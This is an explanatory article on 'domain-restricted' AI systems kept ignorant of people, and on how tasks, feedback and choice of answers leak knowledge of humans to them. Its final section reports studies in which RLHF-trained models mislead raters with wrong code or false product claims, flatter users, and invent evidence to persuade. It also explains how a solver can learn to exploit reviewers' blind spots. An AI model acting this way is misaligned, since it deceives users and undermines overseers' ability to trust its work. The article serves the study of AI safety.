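# The human interface problem for domain-restricted AI

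## What is a domain-restricted AI, and where do people touch it?

A domain-restricted AI is a system whose builders limit it to a technical field, such as mathematics, chemistry or engineering, and keep it from learning about people. The idea comes from AI safety research, and it is appealing because such a system might become extremely good at proving theorems or designing proteins and still have little ability to deceive the person who reads its output.

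Developers build most of today's leading systems differently. Those systems are large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. People wrote most of that text, largely for and about other people, so a network that predicts it well learns a good deal about what people believe, want and find convincing. Such knowledge is a human model, meaning anything inside a system that lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do.

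A domain-restricted AI is supposed to lack a model of humans. But people still have to tell it what to work on, judge whether it did well, and use what it produces, and each of these can expose it to information about people. The human interface problem is how to do these things without giving the AI the knowledge its builders meant to withhold.

### Three versions of the proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described one version of domain-restricted AI in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains that a genie is an AI that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to complete with a bounded amount of effort. A behaviorist genie may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. The name recalls B. F. Skinner's school of psychology,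 which avoided discussing what happens inside people's heads. The restriction covers users, programmers, other AI systems and possibly the AI's own mind, but the AI can still learn as much as it can about material objects and technology. Arbital allows one possible exception, in which the AI models its programmers' intentions somewhat better, but not well enough to manipulate them.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and MIRI, calls for more work on approaches that avoid human models, though it does not design such a system. It defines human models broadly, including those a system learns from people's stated preferences, observed behavior or approval, as well as attempts to imitate human thinking for other purposes. Much of the safety research at the time relied on human models in this sense. For example, *Scalable agent alignment via reward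 modeling* (2018) assumes that a task's objective is available only through the user's intentions, so the agent has to understand them. Kumar and Garrabrant also thought that developers should decide early whether to model humans, because it is important to do it very well if it is a good idea, and best not to do it at all if it is a bad one.

The most concrete recipe is "STEM AI" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes training a model purely on abstract problems from these fields, while using transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal workings) to make sure it is not thinking about anything else. Hubinger does not claim this is sufficient for safety. A model that considers only its technical problems could still create other models that consider the outside world. He also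 notes that STEM AI could not help with research on aligning later AI systems, because its safety depends on its not thinking about people at all. However, some purely technical problems, such as protein folding, have very large economic value.

The proposals differ in how much contact with people they allow. Yudkowsky's version might include a limited model of what the programmers intend. Hubinger takes the technical problems as given and does not discuss who writes them.

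### Why ignorance of people might make a system safer

The main reason is that a system that can predict what overseers will overlook and how they will respond can much more easily hide an activity from them or talk them into something. Kumar and Garrabrant judge that a system with accurate models of people is close, in the space of possible designs, to one that uses those models to manipulate them. Without such models, a bug or a badly chosen goal is less likely to lead to manipulation. Knowledge of reviewers also makes their approval weaker evidence, because people accept a design that looks good to them, and a design can look good without being good. If a system has learned engineering and nothing about its reviewers, an attractive design is fairly strong evidence of sound engineering. If it has also learned what reviewers approve of, the design might be attractive for that reason instead.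 Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as losing the independence of the audit.

To illustrate the possible size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that one in five of a system's designs is good, and that reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 percent. If the system learns to present bad designs so well that reviewers approve 80 percent of them, the probability falls to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.64), or about 22 percent, even though the reviewers and the share of good designs are the same. Keeping that share fixed favors the argument, because a system that understands its users may also produce more designs that are good for them, which would raise the figure. Researchers disagree about whether the added safety would justify making the system less useful.

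### Who turns a wish into a technical task?

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge a difficulty with their own position. A system that learns from human preferences can use them to work out what would be useful. Without that source, useful tasks have to be converted into well-specified tasks that are independent of people. Kumar and Garrabrant write that this must be done "either solely by humans or by systems that do not model humans", both of which are hard.

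People working alone would have to write a formal specification, a statement of the task in a language exact enough for a machine to test whether an answer meets it. They are likely to leave things out, because much of what people want from a task doesn't need to be said to another person. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates this with an imaginary device that steers events toward the future that scores highest on a function defined by its user. As a safeguard, the user can press a button if he regrets the result, and every function gives a huge negative value to futures in which he presses it. In the story, a burning beam kills the user just as he reaches for the button, and this future still scores very well because he never pressed it.

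A machine that does not model people faces a different obstacle, because a vague request mostly lacks information about the person who made it. Suppose a hospital asks for a quiet ventilation fan without saying how quiet, at what distance or at what price. The answers depend on what its patients and staff would accept. A program could ask, but to pick the few questions worth asking from thousands, it needs some idea of what people usually care about, which is already a crude human model. Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how anyone could automate the step without one.

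People would also have to write a specification for the program itself. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) raises a similar worry about a proposed experiment with communities of AI mathematicians, that trying to separate them completely from their human authors risks an infinite regress. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, makes the stronger claim that any AI system interacting with a user must represent the "common ground" the two share, including its social and mental parts. If he is right, a system without models of humans could not have the kind of conversation people usually use to settle what a task is.

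Careful specification does not remove people entirely, either. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal a little about why somebody set them. A transit system has to suit human passengers, and an abstract puzzle carries some trace of its designer. The solver is the domain-restricted system that works on the task, and leakage is information about people that reaches it through the tasks themselves, feedback, or people's choices among its answers.

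### Measuring leakage

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of *n* equally likely options conveys log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among eight conveys three bits.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For two uncertain quantities *X* and *Y* it is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*),

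where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* in bits and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after someone learns *Y*. If the two are independent, the mutual information is zero.

Suppose a buyer is equally likely to care mainly about noise or mainly about cost, so an observer has one bit to learn. Given a choice between a quiet fan and a cheap one, either type of buyer picks the matching fan nine times in ten. The observer then learns about 0.53 bits about the buyer from a single purchase, leaving about 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

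Kumar and Garrabrant's two main concerns are both about mutual information. They want it to be low between a system's outputs and the human judgment used to audit them, and between a system's knowledge and human preferences. Mutual information measures the number of bits shared, regardless of how dangerous they are. Ten bits about how well people hear high notes are probably harmless, but ten bits about which mistakes a particular reviewer tends to miss may not be.

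### One request, three points of contact

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) lists the functions of a useful AI engineering system. Most concern the design work, which consists of generating candidates, testing them in simulation, and evaluating their performance. Two involve people directly, by discussing requirements with users and explaining the finished designs to them. Feedback is a third point of contact, because the solver needs a signal showing which of its attempts were good. The hospital's request for a fan quiet enough for patients to sleep beside involves all three.

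**Stating the task.** An engineer turns the request into a volume of air per hour, a maximum diameter, and a maximum noise level at one meter. These are all physical quantities, but noise limits like this are usually given in A-weighted decibels, which discount low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. The unit therefore contains a rough description of human hearing, and the limit itself reflects something of what sleepers tolerate. So a specification can describe people without mentioning them, although this description is far from a model that could manipulate anyone.

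**Giving feedback.** Someone or something has to score the solver's fans during training or after a poor first attempt. A simulator can compute airflow and noise, and its scores contain little information about people that wasn't already in the specification. If hospital engineers rate the fans by hand, the ratings also reflect the engineers' tastes and blind spots, and training moves the solver toward whatever gets high ratings. Comments on how the solver reached its design tend to reveal more about people than a rating of the result alone.

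In mathematics, a proof assistant can do the rater's work. A person or an AI system uses this software to write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program then checks that each step follows from the rules. This program is a checker, meaning it mechanically tests an answer against a formal specification. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some technical results from research on human feedback may also apply when an independent algorithm supplies the feedback. Humans would still have some influence. If engineers reject and rebuild the system whenever they notice a flaw, then over many rounds they favor systems whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure real but weaker than the pressure from training directly on a model of human approval.

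**Reading and choosing answers.** The solver returns eight fans that all meet the specification, as geometry files with tables of figures. The hospital buys one. If the solver learns which one, it gains up to three bits of information, some of which may concern preferences that nobody wrote down, perhaps for a casing that looks less like machinery. It is harder to keep information about people out of explanations than out of tables, because an explanation that helps a ward manager has to fit what the manager already understands. Drexler assigns this work to a translator, a separate component between the users and the specialist systems.

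Complete isolation would make an AI's output even harder to read. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* asks how anyone could tell whether isolated AI communities were studying the same subjects as human mathematicians, or even mathematics at all.

### What the solver learns, sees and keeps

The consequences of leakage depend on where the information ends up. What a system learns in training stays available for every later task. What it sees during one task, such as the noise limit for the fan, can affect its work on that task, but can affect later tasks only if the system keeps it.

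Drexler proposes separate controls for training and for memory. He would first compress a learning system to its "minimum description length" (MDL), the smallest program that can still learn. Compression should remove vocabulary, history and other facts that learning does not require and that no system could guess unaided. Teachers then control and record what the compressed learner studies, which Drexler calls "knowledge metering". Once the system is in use, operators can start each task from the same saved state, so that nothing from the hospital's request remains when the next customer arrives. The compression step assumes AI systems that can already rewrite and improve other AI systems, but metering and resetting do not depend on that step.

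Resetting a large language model can't prevent it from having a human model. A reset can erase the memory of one user's conversation, but the general knowledge of people that the model learned from its training text remains. If a solver had trained only on simulated airflow, the hospital's specification might be its only source of information on human hearing, and a reset would remove that information. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly think that an AI that trains in a computer-generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop human models than one that trains on text and video made by people.

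Control during the task itself is the least settled part. Drexler would fix the format of inputs and outputs, for example as mathematical expressions or physical engineering specifications. He accepts, though, that in some domains a task will carry significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world, and it may be very hard to judge how much a capable system could infer from it. Yudkowsky's version needs more than a fixed format. Arbital lists among its possible requirements a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modeling a human or something that humans have partly affected, a class that includes every user request.

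Resetting a solver to erase what it learned about the hospital also erases what it discovered about fans. Drexler's more relaxed policy would keep the discoveries in a catalog of designs, in a standard compact form, and admit only those that meet criteria for novelty and performance. The criteria affect leakage. Selecting fans by measured airflow would accumulate engineering knowledge, but selecting the fans customers had bought would also accumulate a record of what customers like.

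## What must a system know about people to follow ordinary instructions?

Most people would prefer to state a task in ordinary language, but ordinary sentences leave out much of what the speaker wants. Listeners recover it partly by reasoning about the speaker, so a system that follows such instructions needs some knowledge of people. How much it needs depends on how much of the language it has to handle. Today's language models learn far more about people than any instruction requires.

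### What speakers leave unsaid

If a ward manager asks an engineer "Could you make the fan quieter?", the engineer takes the question as a request rather than just answering yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) uses a similar request, about closing a door, to illustrate conversational implicature, which is what a hearer can work out from how something is said, beyond what the words themselves mean.

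Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained implicatures by assuming that people cooperate in conversation. They try to give as much information as the purpose requires, tell the truth, stay relevant and be clear. In one example, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the remark would be pointless if he thought it was shut, so the driver concludes that he thinks it is, or at least may be, open.

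Grice described a general pattern for this kind of inference. The hearer assumes that the speaker is cooperating, notices that the remark would be uncooperative unless the speaker believed something further, and assumes the speaker knows the hearer can work this out. Each step concerns what somebody thinks. The hearer also needs the context and some background knowledge, and both people must know they share these.

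Some of that background concerns objects, which a domain-restricted AI may know well. Grice compared conversation to mending a car. A mechanic who needs four screws expects his helper to hand him four, rather than two or six. A helper who understood cars but nothing about the people who fix them could find the right number by counting the holes.

Other gaps depend on the person. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, separate details that a speaker expects the listener to infer from details the speaker doesn't care about. The first group includes cases where the speaker has a definite result in mind, trusts the listener's judgment, or finds out what he wants only after seeing a result he dislikes. A hospital's request might not mention the color of the fan because any color will do, or because its staff assume nobody would put a black machine over a patient's bed. The request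 reads the same either way, so the solver can't tell which is true without knowing something about hospitals or the people in them.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this is psychology. Grice held that what a speaker means on a particular occasion depends entirely on what the speaker intends, so fully understanding an instruction would require representing an intention in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Lepore and Stone, who argued in 2015 that linguistic rules govern most, perhaps all, of what Grice attributed to reasoning about speakers, with Recanati, who argued in 2010 that such reasoning plays a larger part than most people recognize. If Lepore and Stone are right, a system could follow many requests by learning conventions, such as that "could you" usually introduces a request, without modeling anyone's mind. Those conventions are still facts about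 how people talk, but knowing them is far from having a model that could be used to manipulate someone.

### From "blue" to the blue square

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model expresses Grice's reasoning as arithmetic. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced it with a guessing game. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through the standard case, which has three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants a listener to pick out one of them and can use only one word, "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The speaker says "blue".

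A literal listener, who knows only what the words mean, rules out the green square. Nothing favors either of the other two objects, so the listener gives each a probability of 1/2.

In the model, a speaker chooses each word with a probability proportional to how often it would lead a literal listener to the right object. For the blue circle, "blue" would succeed half the time and "circle" every time. Dividing 1/2 and 1 by their total gives probabilities of 1/3 for "blue" and 2/3 for "circle". For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so the speaker is equally likely to use either.

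| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

**The listener who models the speaker.** This listener works backward from the word to the object with Bayes' rule, which weighs each object by how likely the speaker was to mean it in the first place and how likely the speaker would then have been to use that word. If all three objects were equally likely at the start, only the "blue" column of the table matters:

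*P*(blue square | "blue") = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5.

The blue square now has a probability of 60 percent and the blue circle 40 percent, because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

The shift from 50 to 60 percent comes entirely from the listener's model of the speaker, since the objects and the meanings of the words are the same in both calculations. If the listener thought that speakers pick at random among the words that are true of an object, "blue" would have a probability of 1/2 for both the circle and the square, and Bayes' rule would give 50 percent for each.

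The listener also needs to know how careful this speaker is. RSA represents this with a number, α, and raises the literal listener's success rates to the power α before comparing the words. The example uses α = 1. With α = 4, the speaker almost always chooses the more informative word, and the probability of the blue square rises to about 89 percent. With α = 0, the speaker chooses among the true words at random, and the probability returns to 50 percent.

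The best guess also depends on what people are likely to talk about. If people are twice as likely to mention the circle as the square, the probability of the blue square falls to 3/7, or about 43 percent, and the circle becomes the better guess. Frank and Goodman knew of no way to calculate such expectations in advance, so they measured them by telling participants that a speaker had used an unfamiliar word and asking which object it referred to.

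In their experiment, 206 people bet on which word they would use for an object, and another 263 bet on which object a speaker meant. The average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. But Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* that only about 17 percent of the items had the structure of the "blue" example, in which thinking about the speaker picks out one object. They ran a version with 3,374 participants and compared RSA with a literal listener that used only word meanings and people's prior expectations. The literal listener fit the answers slightly better, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87 for RSA.

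On items like "blue", speakers behaved much as RSA predicts. When they had to identify the object with a unique shape, 94 percent named the shape. Listeners did not use this pattern to interpret color words. After a color word, 49 percent chose the object RSA rates as more likely and 51 percent chose the other. A second experiment gave RSA more support. The object it rates as more likely was chosen by 64 percent of listeners when the pictures showed boots and mittens, and by 56 percent when they showed circles and squares.

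Participants in the first experiment answered a single question for 33 cents, so they had little reason to think hard about the speaker, and the result is weak evidence about ordinary conversation. Still, it suggests that a listener loses very little by taking words literally when there are only a few possible meanings. This is encouraging for domain-restricted AI, although the study's literal listener still relied on a measurement of what people expect others to mention.

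### What training on human text adds

The speaker model in the example consists of one rule about word choice and a few numbers. Language models instead learn language from human writing, so they also learn about jealousy and flattery, which they don't need to understand a request for a fan. They may also be able to guess things about whoever wrote the request.

A system that handles language might contain a human model for two separate reasons. Interpreting an instruction requires some model of the person who gave it, though a designer could in principle keep that model small. Training on human text adds a broader model of people, whether or not following instructions requires one. Kumar and Garrabrant raise the related concern that when developers want a system to match some human ability, the relevant parts of human thinking may carry information about preferences that is hard to separate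 out. Language looks like such an ability, since a system learns what "quiet" means and who complains about noise from the same sentences.

Researchers have tested how well language models understand what people believe and intend. Early tests used stories about false beliefs. In one, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what the person thinks is inside. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 passed the standard story in 2023 but failed when the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed details so that the person would no longer be mistaken. GPT-4 later matched humans on a large collection of false-belief tasks and did better than people on irony and other non-literal language, though in another comparison it performed at the level of six-year-old children.

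*On the Same Wavelength* (2025) used a party game to test newer models. A speaker sees a scale between two opposites and a target number from 0 to 100, then gives a short clue to help a listener guess the number. For a target of 70 on the scale from hot to cold, the clue was "early winter", and people's average guess was 76.3. The researchers built 100 of these problems with 708 participants and collected 40 human guesses for each. They tested a range of models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the strongest came close to human accuracy. Guesses from the best model in each family typically correlated above 0.9 with the average human guess, although people's guesses varied more than the models' did.

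Adding RSA's explicit reasoning about the speaker to the models did not significantly improve their accuracy at guessing. Perhaps the models had already learned how people choose clues, or perhaps the literal meaning of a good clue is enough, as it largely was for the listeners in the experiments of Sikos and colleagues.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, found clearer weaknesses. In one of their 271 items, Bo offers to help and Aya answers that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could buy them. Aya then adds that they have probably done it by now, which cancels that implication. The researchers checked whether a model rated the implied belief as more likely true than false, and whether it lowered that rating after the canceling remark. For comparison, 90 people rated how likely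 each implied belief was, with or without the remark.

The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognizing that "some" usually implies "not all" and at recognizing implied connections in newspaper articles. However, models struggled to do better than chance on 50 items from real conversations. They also had trouble with canceled implications in realistic settings, which people handled easily. Fifty items is a small sample, and some implications were debatable, since the two linguists who checked a first batch agreed 85 percent of the time on whether an implication was plausible.

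In a control test from the same study, the researchers withheld the context or the remark itself, and the models often still identified the implied belief. When they did, they were relying on general expectations about people and situations, learned from text, rather than reasoning about the particular speaker. If that is typical, training on human text gives a system a lot of the broad knowledge that builders of a domain-restricted AI want to keep out, but less reliably teaches it the narrow skill they could use.

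### Getting by with less language

Programs followed English instructions long before large language models existed. Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, which moved colored blocks and pyramids around a simulated tabletop. A user could type an order to find a block taller than the one the program was holding and put it into a box. The program displayed the meaning it had chosen for "it" when the word was ambiguous. If the user mentioned "the pyramid" and there were several, it prompted the user to specify which one.

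Winograd wrote SHRDLU's rules by hand. Its only knowledge of people was some conventions about how they word requests and refer to things already mentioned, and a programmer could read all of it in the code. This was technically a human model, but a tiny one, and it included nothing about what people fear or find persuasive.

The "blue" example shows why a program like SHRDLU can do without a better model of the speaker. Taken literally, "blue" reduces the listener's uncertainty from 1.58 bits to 1 bit. The model of the speaker removes only another 0.03 bits, whereas an answer to "Square or circle?" removes all the remaining uncertainty. Asking works much better than guessing when a program can list the possibilities, and SHRDLU could because its world contained only a handful of objects. But it could handle no subject beyond the tabletop. Nobody can list everything that a hospital might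 mean by a quiet fan, and later attempts to extend hand-built programs to open-ended subjects were hindered by the amount of everyday knowledge they required.

Controlled languages restrict grammar but not subject matter. Norbert Fuchs and colleagues at the University of Zurich began developing Attempto Controlled English in the 1990s. It reads like English, but a program can translate each valid sentence into logic in exactly one way, because fixed rules settle every structural ambiguity. In ordinary English, "The customer inserts a card with a code" might mean that the code is on the card or that the customer uses the code to insert it. In Attempto, "with a code" always modifies "inserts". To say that the code is on the card, a writer has to use "a card that carries a code".

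With this arrangement, the system doesn't need a model of how people think, but the writer has to learn how it interprets sentences. That takes practice and limits how naturally the writer can phrase things. The rules also don't make vague words precise. Attempto can translate "The fan is quiet" into a statement that a certain fan has the property "quiet", but the translation doesn't specify a noise level in decibels. Wagner and colleagues observe that moving from natural language to a formal specification often means settling what the speaker left open. With a controlled language, the writer has to do this.

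A system that accepts only a fixed set of commands needs to know even less about people. Computer-controlled milling machines accept codes for operations such as moving a tool in a straight line to given coordinates at a given speed. A fan-design system could similarly offer one field each for airflow, diameter and noise. Each entry would have a single meaning, so the solver would need no knowledge of how people talk. But the designers would have to anticipate what customers might want, and a hospital could not ask for a casing that looked less like machinery. The list of fields would reveal the same small amount about customers each time the system was used.

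### A limited model of what the programmers intend

Arbital allows the behaviorist genie an exception, a somewhat better model of its programmers' intentions. This is a possible compromise, but the page doesn't explain how to build such a model or measure when it becomes good enough for the genie to manipulate the programmers.

The "blue" example supports the idea. One rule about word choice moved the listener toward the more likely object, and nobody could manipulate a person just by knowing that people tend to choose specific words. A fan solver could similarly contain a fixed set of designs that a request might describe and a fixed rule about how engineers word their requests. If nobody updated this component between tasks, it would stay as small as its designers made it.

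However, a system that can run this calculation to understand people already has part of what it would need to mislead them. The listener's model of the speaker includes a procedure for choosing words by their effect on somebody's beliefs. In the game, the speaker uses this procedure to lead the listener to the right object, but the same formula would pick words that lead to any other object. The system would still lack a detailed model of how a particular person reacts, or any reason to mislead them. The small version is harmless because it contains so little about anyone, and it would lose that protection as it became more detailed.

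Following ordinary requests can require a more detailed model of the speaker. Scontras and colleagues describe extensions of RSA for speakers who don't know all the facts and for speakers who want to be polite as well as informative. Programmers are often in both positions. If a programmer writes "maybe a little quieter, if that's not too much trouble", the system has to judge whether "maybe" expresses doubt or politeness, and a rule about specific words will not help.

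Enforcing the limit would also be difficult. Arbital outlines two types of design. One would detect when a problem was starting to involve minds and send it to a set of permitted models. The other would use only known algorithms, could not improve itself, and would have human monitors approve each new subject. The monitors could not keep up if the system tried to open a new area of human modeling every second. Arbital also concedes that limiting a system's understanding of minds would rule out several obvious ways of teaching it what its users' commands are meant to achieve.

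A commenter on the same page doubts that the restriction would help much, finding it hard to imagine developers who have more or less solved the problem of controlling an AI and then get into trouble because it starts thinking about people. Such a failure would point to a deeper fault, which would probably cause harm in some other way. This is a good reason not to make the restriction the main safeguard, but a weaker objection to keeping the model of the programmers small as one precaution among several, because a fault that developers have missed does less damage in a system that knows less about them.

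A limited model of programmers seems most practical when their requests follow standard engineering practice, because most of what the requests leave out concerns the machine. It is least practical when programmers discover what they want by looking at results. They would then have to correct the system repeatedly, and if it kept what it learned, its model of them would soon stop being limited.

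## What does human feedback teach a system about people?

Even a solver that receives every task as a formal specification can learn what its reviewers like from the grades they give its designs. How much it learns depends on who or what grades the designs, and on whether the grades cover only the result or also how the solver reached it.

### How ratings become a reward

The usual way to train a language model on human judgment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, *r*. In the standard formula,

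*P*(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))),

so two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Developers then train the original model by trial and error to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is a human model by definition, since its whole purpose is to predict what people approve of. The model in training never sees inside it, but it learns which features of an answer raise the score.

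Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish what developers want, such as a correct answer, from the ratings people give when short of time. People overlook subtle errors and often approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and a reward model trained on their ratings inherits these weaknesses. Where approval and correctness differ, a system can earn more reward by predicting what the rater will approve than by doing the task better.

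A solver can learn its reviewers' blind spots from their approvals and rejections alone, without reading anything about people. Suppose hospital engineers reject nine in ten fan designs that contain an airflow error, but only one in ten that contain a vibration error, because vibration is harder to judge from a drawing. A solver that initially makes both errors equally often loses nine times as much reward for the airflow errors, so training will tend to remove those first. If careful vibration analysis takes effort that the solver could spend on something the engineers notice, training may never remove the vibration errors.

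### Judging the result or judging the method

Garrabrant discussed this problem in February 2021 with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who doubted that avoiding human models was a promising approach. Shah proposed placing systems on a scale from 0 to 10 for how much they model humans. He thought a system's place depends mainly on what people want it to do, and much less on where its feedback comes from. On this view, a physics system would learn little about people even if people trained it.

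The two were mostly discussing iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed method in which a system learns from human experts who have AI helpers. Garrabrant objected that the method requires the experts to oversee the system as well as solve physics problems. Even if the physics had nothing to do with people, the oversight might bring in much that is particular to humans.

Shah restated the objection as a difference between two types of feedback. Outcome feedback depends only on the result, so it can be largely independent of people. Process feedback also depends on how the system reached the result. No one knows of a correct, human-independent standard for judging a line of reasoning, so reviewers rely on their own habits of thought, and the system learns them. Shah provisionally accepted this for physics. He said afterward that he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim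 because he hadn't appreciated this point.

Shah illustrated this with two invented figures. Process feedback might multiply the information about people by ten on a physics task, but might add 1 percent on a sales or marketing task, because that task already requires so much knowledge of people. Shah said he had made up the ten, and he offered no measurement for the 1 percent.

Process feedback can convey more information about people than feedback on final answers alone. A reviewer who marks a final answer right or wrong conveys at most one bit, while one who marks each of 20 steps acceptable or unacceptable conveys up to 20. Most of those bits may concern physics, since a step that violates conservation of energy is wrong whoever reads it. But when two steps are both valid and the reviewer favors the more familiar one, the mark reveals the reviewer's preference.

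Garrabrant agreed that process feedback would add little information in marketing, but suspected it would still bring the system somewhat closer to manipulation. He thought strict instructions might reduce the leakage in physics. He said that if the method works as intended, well-intentioned aliens could replace the human experts with almost no loss, which would mean that the useful part of the method isn't specific to people. An audience member replied that real experts would still reveal things about themselves through side channels. Garrabrant conceded this in theory, but hoped a system could do something valuable before the side channels mattered.

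### Answering questions the way people would

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, identified another way feedback could teach a system about people. A system trained to answer questions could learn to answer honestly or to predict what a person would say. Training may reward both equally, since people mark an answer correct when it agrees with what they believe. Keeping the system ignorant of people might make prediction harder and so favor honest answers.

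Christiano thought that hiding information about people would help with only part of the problem. Hiding all of it would prevent a system from answering questions by reusing a human model it already had for some other purpose. In practice, some information would leak anyway, because man-made objects reveal which concepts come naturally to their makers. Even if nothing leaked, the system could still infer how people see the world from the training answers themselves.

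Suppose engineers train the fan solver to answer "Is this fan quiet?" and mark its answers against a test report from each fan's first day of use. The solver's simulation also tracks bearing wear, which will make some fans rattle within a month. The engineers don't know about the wear, so they mark "yes" as correct for these fans too. After enough examples, the solver can work out the rule that connects the report to the engineers' answer. It gets full marks by following that rule, but not by mentioning the rattle. In the process, it learns what the engineers know and what they miss, although nobody gave it data about them.

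This argument applies most strongly to systems that describe their work in people's terms. A solver that returns only geometry files for a simulator to score never receives this kind of training. Christiano also distrusted any approach that depends on hiding facts from an increasingly capable system, though he was willing to return to such an approach if others failed.

### Experiments on training for approval

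In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people without making them more correct. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

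Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs. Correctness hardly improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the setting where approval rose by 9.4. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent in that same setting, and from 29.6 to 47.9 percent for programs.

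The reward for the programs was automated. Reviewers in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and a reviewer's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two reviewers. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that reviewers wrote during the study, though the model had never seen those tests. An automated reward modeled on people's habits can therefore teach a system to exploit those habits.

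The reading result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When they gave both models the passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. The original model had stayed near 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing.

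Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found shortened problem statements in the programming task but did not retrain that model. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since human evaluators often lack it too. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The two studies suggest that RLHF can improve correctness when the rater and the model have enough information. They provide less evidence about a solver whose designs are too complex for its reviewers to check, because the raters' lack of information would then be a real condition rather than a bug.

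Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied another case in which raters lack information: they judge advice before seeing its consequences. The researchers built a shopping assistant that could see features of three products that were hidden from the customer. They trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulation of how the purchase turned out. A language model gave the ratings during training, but 200 people then tried the assistants.

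| Result with human customers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Customers liked the two assistants about equally at first, but the first version had learned to claim falsely that products met customers' requirements, for example that a television had 8K resolution. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. Customers who used the first version averaged below 0, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Asking for ratings later removed much of the benefit of a false claim, although those ratings still reflected what customers wanted.

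The problem also appears outside the laboratory. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a finding by Sharma and colleagues that human raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

The effect is larger when the reward is persuasion itself. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a small language model prosecute historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far it shifted a juror toward conviction. When the juror started with a 10 percent belief in conviction, training increased the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 in one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 in another. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial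 to more than six. Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts, so honest persuasion could earn reward too, but the reward did not distinguish it from fabrication. The juror was another language model, so the experiment shows a system adapting to a model judge rather than to people.

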